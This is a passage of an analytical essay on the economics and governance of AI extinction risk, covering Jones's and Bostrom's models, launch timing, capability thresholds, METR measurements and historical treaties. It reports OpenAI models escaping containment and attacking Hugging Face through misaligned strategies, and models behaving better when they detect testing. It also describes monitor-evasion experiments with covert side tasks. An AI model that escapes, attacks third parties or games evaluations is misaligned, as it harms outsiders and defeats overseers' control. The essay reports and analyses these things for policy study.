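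This means there can be a point where further growth isn't worth the risk, even if no step is riskier than the last. Suppose every doubling of income carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction. With utility of 7 − 1/c, people should accept the doublings from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, but refuse the one from 4 to 8, because it justifies a risk of only 1.8 per cent. With logarithmic utility, they should keep accepting doublings until they are more than a trillion times richer than today. If the risk grows with each step, as people who fear superintelligence expect, they should stop sooner in both cases.

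### How much extra income is worth

Jones studies the same choice over time. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, and each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people become richer, they value life more highly relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

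With logarithmic utility, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer but have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With utility of 7 − 1/c, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent rather than 1, they should never start under either formula. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but with logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the result from 40 years of very rapid growth to none.

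In his second model, people face a single risk at the moment they adopt AI, and incomes would grow by 2 per cent a year without it. Economists call the rate at which extra income loses its value "risk aversion". Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1, and the 7 − 1/c formula has one of 2. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income at once | Infinite income and half the death rate |
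|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, infinite income justifies a risk of 7.1 per cent here, compared with 14 per cent in the single-step example. The figure halves because the case for a dangerous step should include only the benefit that step adds, and ordinary growth would eventually bring half of the benefit anyway, after allowing for the model's lower weight on later years.

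Economists estimate risk aversion from everyday choices, such as how much people work when their pay changes. Nobody knows whether those estimates apply when human survival is at stake. Jones finds the result for logarithmic utility unappealing, because it implies that people would accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of infinite wealth. If he is right, extra income alone justifies only a small risk.

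The risk worth accepting also depends on a person's income. With utility of 7 − 1/c, someone living on half the average income should accept a risk of about 17 per cent to double that income, compared with 8 per cent for someone on the average. But in these models everyone gets the same proportional gain. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would still bear the full risk but have much less reason to accept it.

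### Longer lives and the cost of delay

Halving the death rate matters so much in Jones's table because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra income. A cure for cancer and the prevention of extinction both raise a person's chance of being alive next year. Jones assumes that the death rate without AI is 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that AI halves that rate, raising life expectancy to 200. The risk worth accepting would be much lower if safer AI tools could deliver most of those extra years, since the more dangerous AI would then add few more.

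Bostrom (2026) accepts far greater risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and he counts only the interests of people already alive. On his assumptions, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

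Those limits come from comparing launching now with never launching. Jones's calculations leave out the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added this option to Jones's model and in August 2025 corrected a programming error in the results. The corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean that about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive die, while extinction would kill everyone. For people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The delay would be justified if it cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, but not if it cut it only to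 9.5 per cent.

Bostrom makes a similar calculation for different starting risks and rates of progress in safety. If the risk begins at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay in his basic model is eight months. If it begins at 50 per cent, the best delay is about nine years, and at 5 per cent the model favours launching at once. At this rate of progress, his formula implies launching as soon as the risk falls to about 19 per cent.

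That result depends heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that one in 40 of them dies each year, which is more than three times the actual death rate. Most people now alive will die decades from now, in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model assumes. With realistic death rates in the same formula, people who start with a 20 per cent risk should wait about ten years instead of eight months, and launch when the risk is about 7 per cent. That is still a very large risk, but the ten-year wait is longer than many supporters of pacing have asked for.

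Giving less weight to later years also lengthens the wait, because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be much better than life today, people have more reason to hurry.

Other assumptions concern outcomes besides death or a very long life. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Accounting for them would lower the acceptable risk. Another reader asked why he treats medical breakthroughs without superintelligence as a side case. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer.

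The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. But what people want also depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. The mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he wrote in *Full speed ahead* that AI might kill him before he reached 65. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

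### What people can learn by waiting

Waiting is worth more when people use the time to find out how dangerous a technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm their pupils.

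Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one illustration, people start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. An industry should switch to the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The industries that could do the least harm should therefore go first, and the rest should follow faster as confidence grows.

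Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and that the annual damage in each would be one to five times its output. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

If a technology could do great damage, it should spread more slowly the faster it improves. Its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness, so being unable to abandon it becomes more harmful. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses relatively little. If the possible damage is small, however, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner. Opposite policies could therefore be right for a scheduling assistant and a system that runs a power grid, even if both used the same model.

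The exact numbers are not very reliable. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20 per cent by doubling the roughly 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe that AI experts gave in a survey. They also assume that people learn at the same speed no matter how much they use the technology. If people discover dangers mainly by using it, some early adoption in low-risk industries would be worthwhile as an experiment. The model covers only adoption, so it leaves out harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

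Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies pay after they cause harm often works better than restricting a technology beforehand. This is a good argument about ordinary damage, but not about extinction or any disaster too large for a company to pay for.

Bostrom thinks most of the learning about safety will come once developers have built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence. Until then, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Afterwards, they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety work. He expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months, and slower progress after that. In his more detailed models, the best strategy is therefore often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

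The same models show why a fixed launch date is a poor plan. If researchers can run informative tests, they should launch sooner when the system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. But Bostrom assumes that all the danger of superintelligence comes at launch. If the system could escape or deceive its testers before launch, the period of fastest learning would also be dangerous, and there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. A developer would also need to be able to stop at the crucial moment, which is hard when its rivals are only months behind.

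He does not present the paper as an argument for any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, a pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one when it would be useful. An exemption for national security might move AI development into military laboratories, where outsiders would see less of it.

### Whether faster growth could be safer

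All these calculations assume that the world would be fairly safe without further progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) question that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Some dangerous technologies already exist, and people remain exposed to them until they have better protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year until it develops reliable defences against engineered pandemics. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If faster progress cuts that to 50 years, the total risk falls to about 4.9 per cent.

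Stopping all progress would not help, because even a small annual risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The annual risk might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. As people grow richer, they value further consumption less and survival more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. A government that responds to this will let risk rise while people are poor and force it down once they are rich. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the coefficient of risk aversion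 is above 1.

In their example, faster growth slightly improves humanity's chance of long-term survival. They choose figures that put today's risk at about 0.1 per cent a year and the chance of long-term survival at about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

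This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one for building superintelligence quickly. It applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from living with technologies that already exist. Creating a superintelligence mainly carries transition risk, which comes from developing something new, like drawing a ball from Bostrom's urn. Drawing faster only brings the same dangers forward if each draw has its own fixed risk, but it raises the total risk if hurried or simultaneous experiments are more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that stopping altogether would avoid that risk.

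The argument also assumes that every relevant technology speeds up together. The paper includes a simple case in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve at their old pace, which reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. The main result therefore does not support advancing AI capability faster than safety research.

Wealth does not always make governments more careful. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum discussion of an early draft, one reader objected that fear of a rival can lead countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while their citizens were becoming much richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the benefit of acceleration could disappear or reverse if governments respond badly to the risk. They also say their findings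 are no argument against regulating dangerous uses of technology, because in their model stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer.

### How much future people count

Bostrom's estimate of the harm from delaying superintelligence leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Suppose we include them, and that humanity could survive for another million years, with every year mattering equally. A one-year delay would then lose at most one millionth of the future's value. It would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.0001 percentage points, thousands of times less than the 0.75 points needed when only people now alive count.

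Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely. His new paper starts instead from what philosophers call a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

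Some readers in the LessWrong discussion thought this was an unreasonable basis for public decisions, because living people want their children to outlive them and care what happens to humanity. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth, and that governments spend far more on present citizens than on the distant future. But someone can care much more about living people and still give the future some weight. If losing humanity's future is only as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, counting both makes extinction twice as bad as counting the deaths alone. Cutting the risk by 0.4 percentage points would then be more than enough to justify a year's delay.

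Jones found an exception to the rule that concern for the future favours caution. When AI only raises incomes, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as we give more weight to future people. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. If we care only about the total number of years lived, a 50 per cent risk of extinction is just acceptable.

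This exception arises because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could adopt the same technology later at a lower risk, Aguirre's point about waiting would apply, and only those who died during the delay would miss the longer lives. Concern for the future is then a strong reason to wait, as long as waiting makes AI safer and eventually ends.

Jones also admits that his models treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equal to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

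### Why a private developer would stop too late

Even if everyone agreed about the value of income, life and the future, a company would have reason to keep adding capability past the point that was best for society. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt a dangerous technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms would adopt AI early when they should wait.

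The people who run a company would die in an extinction like everyone else, so they have a personal reason to be careful. If extra money quickly loses value as people get richer, a billionaire should be less willing than a poor person to risk death for more of it. But Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, warns that selfish people who value their own survival can still be expected to accept larger risks than would be right for humanity, because they ignore the loss of future generations. Better safety methods might therefore increase the total danger if they made a gamble acceptable to such people before it was acceptable for everyone else.

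Competition greatly raises the level of risk at which a developer should stop. Suppose the next step would raise a developer's utility from 6 to 6.5 and carries the same risk of extinction however many companies take it. If no one else could take the step, the developer should accept a risk of up to about 8 per cent. But suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will take it anyway, and the developer gains only if it takes the step itself. Holding back gives up the whole gain but removes only a tenth of the danger, so the developer should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. A rule that reliably stopped its rivals as well would bring its limit back to about 8 per cent.

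## Whether the danger point can be recognised in time

A rule that stopped every developer at the same point would remove the pressure to gamble, but regulators would have to know where that point should be. Jones and Bostrom could assume a figure for the risk of the next step, whereas regulators have to find one. Regulators can set capability thresholds in advance, so that stricter rules or a halt begin once a model reaches a certain level of ability, or they can let development continue, watch for signs of trouble and respond when they see them.

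### Too early to know, too late to change

Both approaches face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change the course of a new technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. City governments could easily have kept cars out of town centres in 1900 but had little reason to. By 1960 they had good reasons, but people had already arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

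Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because people could learn too little from the models of the time, which is the first half of the dilemma. The second half, that a technology becomes hard to control once it is established, applies as companies build AI into their work and developers publish models that nobody can recall. Decades passed between these two stages with cars, but governments may have only months in which they know enough about AI to act and can still do so easily.

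Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible and correct mistakes as they appear is sensible for most uses of AI, but it doesn't help with a mistake that nobody survives. Thresholds are better suited to that case. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI, recommends agreeing on warning signs before they appear, in areas including computing power, dangerous abilities, job losses and cyberattacks. Otherwise, it warns, people may let a problem worsen gradually and react only when it is dire. Committing in advance also guards against wishful thinking about the latest warning sign.

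The best-known proposal of this kind is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Suggested examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human supervision.

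A red line makes clear what is forbidden but gives little warning that an AI system is approaching it. A government that waits for a system to copy itself across the internet will respond only after the line has been crossed. Each red line therefore needs a lower threshold that testers can measure, such as a model managing to copy itself in a sealed laboratory.

### What the measures track and miss

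| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The resources that go into a model | Better methods, and compute that the finished model uses while working |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can do particular harmful things, such as help design a weapon | Dangers nobody thought to test, and abilities the model hides |
| Length of task completed | How much work an agent can do by itself | Work that is hard to score, and whether the agent would do harm |
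| Pretraining loss or perplexity | How well a model predicts text after the first stage of training | Everything that later training adds |
| Developers' ability to monitor a model | Whether people would notice bad behaviour | How much damage the model could do before they stopped it |

Compute is the only one of these that inspectors can know before training begins, so the draft treaties rely on it. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models each year as training methods improve.

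Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear. A model that helps a tester design a weapon is dangerous in at least that respect, but one that doesn't may be harmless, may be holding back, or may not have been asked in the right way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware when somebody is testing them, and that they behave better when they are aware of it. The tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

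### METR's figures on task length

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced a more general measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The model may need only minutes for work that takes a person ten hours.

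In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any AI model, measured by how long tasks take people, was about an hour. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach about 170 hours, a working month, in less than ten months.

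The full title of the report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tests contain few tasks that models still cannot do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model released in February whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. METR's older collection had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95 per cent confidence range for its horizon therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 13 months of progress at the current rate of doubling.

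Harder tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a law that took effect at a certain horizon could start about four months too early or too late. Each doubling also doesn't represent an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that the jump from 3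 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

A bigger doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Models also do worse where success takes judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Even there, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

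This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a research laboratory by itself, but it offers less reassurance about cyberattacks.

### METR's figures on pretraining loss

Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to guessing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower loss means better prediction.

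*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published in November for 13 models tested on some of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2 per cent a year to falling about 14 per cent a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

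Part of the acceleration may come from OpenAI clearing a research backlog, which it can do only once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The cause of the acceleration matters a great deal for forecasting when models will reach the next capability limit, but it hardly matters for the limit itself, because a model is equally capable whether its developer got there through a backlog or a breakthrough.

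Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable.

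The measures also conflict. OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in early 2026, but two broader capability indexes do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such disputes have no clean answer, because nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each step means the same amount, as a degree does on a thermometer. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This undermines most claims that AI progress is speeding up or stalling. It matters less for thresholds, since a regulator who wants to stop models more capable than a known one only needs to rank them.

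### Whether people can still see what a model is doing

OpenAI's proposed limits would let capability rise only as developers become better at monitoring their models. Including monitoring is useful because a model becomes more dangerous if its supervisors become less able to monitor it, even if its abilities stay the same.

METR has tried to measure this by giving agents a second task alongside an ordinary one and asking another model to catch them doing it. How accurately the monitoring model caught them depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A developer that passed such a test this year could therefore fail it next year with the same monitor and a better agent.

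Researchers disagree about how well people could ever understand the inner workings of AI models. Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued in October that these workings may follow a logic that researchers have misread. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of leading models below 0.01 per cent. Miotti cites Amodei's figure of 3 per cent. The two estimates can differ by a factor of more than 300 because nobody has defined full understanding, and a legal limit would need that definition.

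### Anthropic's disputed threshold

Anthropic has already had to decide whether it has crossed a threshold that it set in advance in its safety policy. The threshold, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI's work plausibly explains the speedup.

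After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated in early November that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

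The dispute is partly about causes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain later.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The threshold gave the public a definite promise to hold Anthropic to, but Anthropic still controls most of the evidence about whether it has kept that promise.

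### The attack on Hugging Face as a warning sign

The attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, and the immediate damage was limited.

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. It seemed to be the clear warning that some people had wanted. Amodei warns against dismissing it just because it did so little harm.

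Others attribute the incident to ordinary negligence. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that poor security caused it, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts the blame from a company to its product. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and that journalists too readily accepted the industry's account of how powerful the agents were.

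Both sides can be right, because weak precautions explain how the models got out and the models' training explains why they attacked anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. If security was the whole problem, better containment should stop further escapes even as models improve, but if the models' behaviour is also at fault, containment will have to keep improving as fast as the models do. The escape in September does not show which is the case, since OpenAI may have remained careless or may have found containment harder than its critics suppose.

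The incident also tested how well people react to warnings. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice the attack for several days. Afterwards, people drew opposite lessons from it. Safety campaigners feared what freely available models would do once they caught up, while dozens of companies formed an alliance to build open-source AI for defence. A warning sign leads to a decision only if people have agreed beforehand what they will do when they see it.

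### Why experts' estimates differ so much

Society could also ask experts how close the danger is. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and in January 2024 they published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The results are now dated, because the respondents had seen nothing like today's agents. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more.

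Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

The newest estimates come from small groups that follow the field closely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, even the member who expected it soonest had given only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. METR's investigation of Anthropic changed their minds. Mowshowitz thinks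 full recursive self-improvement on such a schedule would probably kill everyone.

Estimates of the risk vary so widely partly because each one multiplies several guesses. Suppose one expert gives a 90 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within 20 years, a 50 per cent chance that people then lose control and an 80 per cent chance that they never regain it, which makes the total risk 36 per cent. Another expert gives 50, 10 and 30 per cent, for a total of 1.5 per cent. The experts differ by at most a factor of five on any one guess, but by a factor of 24 on the result. There are no past cases to check either estimate against. Estimates also depend on what each expert expects governments to do, so two experts who agree about the technology can give very different numbers if only one expects a slowdown.

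Such estimates are too unstable to trigger a law, but they can still guide a decision that would be the same across most of the range. For example, if a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by a fifth, it would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay, whether the risk began at 5 per cent or at 36.

### Whether danger rises gradually or abruptly

Reacting to warning signs works only if danger grows slowly enough to give some. Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis predicts that it will, but danger can rise abruptly even when ability improves smoothly. If an attack takes 20 steps and fails when any one goes wrong, an agent that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed in about 1 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent reliability it succeeds in 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent in 82 per cent. Testers who measured single steps would see steady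 progress while the full attack went from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding.

Ability itself might also jump if AI speeds up its own development. Cotra infers how much researchers' work has sped up from METR's estimate that the pace of AI progress has doubled. Part of that progress comes from adding compute, so for the total to double, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, so researchers' work must have sped up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas also run out sooner, Cotra puts the present speedup at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve. If each new model speeds up the work further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

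Cotra calls that extrapolation naive. It assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow everything down. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no such bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Even if AI capabilities grow gradually, governments would have to act well before the danger point. At the rate METR currently estimates, the length of task that AI can complete grows tenfold in a year. A government that needs a year to pass and enforce a rule would therefore have to act when AI can complete tasks a tenth as long as those it considers dangerous. If the measured task lengths might be 2.3 times too low, it would have to act when they reach about a twenty-third of the dangerous length.

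Supporters of prohibition accept a wide safety margin, which is why Aguirre and the MIRI researchers set their limits far below superintelligence. They are right to do so if danger rises abruptly, but if it rises gradually, society gives up many models that would have been safe. Pacing depends on each model being only a little more capable than the last, because a wait of 60 or 90 days gives no useful warning if a single new model raises an agent's reliability from 80 to 99 per cent. Limiting the increase in capability from one model to the next may therefore matter more than the length of the wait.

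The case for relying on institutions to adapt depends most on gradual change, because hospitals and power companies can learn only from failures they survive. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, which is reassuring if danger grows slowly but would be equally true the day before an abrupt rise. Opponents of limits, who usually cite this record, therefore also need a reason to think an abrupt rise is unlikely. Experiments have found that groups cooperate less when they do not know where a dangerous threshold lies, so doubt about where the danger begins also makes a shared limit harder to negotiate.

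## How well institutions have governed earlier dangerous technologies

Governments have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, sometimes while scientists were still arguing about the size of the danger. People debating limits on AI tend to cite the past agreements that support their view. A fairer test is to look at four cases with very different results: the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the first experiments in genetic engineering.

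### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause many more skin cancers and damage crops. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

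The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls. Scientists who advise the treaty's members expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

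*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies, and financial help that encouraged developing countries to cooperate. The consensus was not complete, because governments signed before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The alternatives probably mattered more. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell the replacements, so a ban did not threaten its future. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

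The agreement also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, even though governments were reporting almost no production. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

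### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium supplies and all dangerous nuclear work, but this first attempt at nuclear control failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which powerful people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

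The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up its chance of building one. A treaty that froze AI capability today would raise the same suspicion in China, because American companies are ahead.

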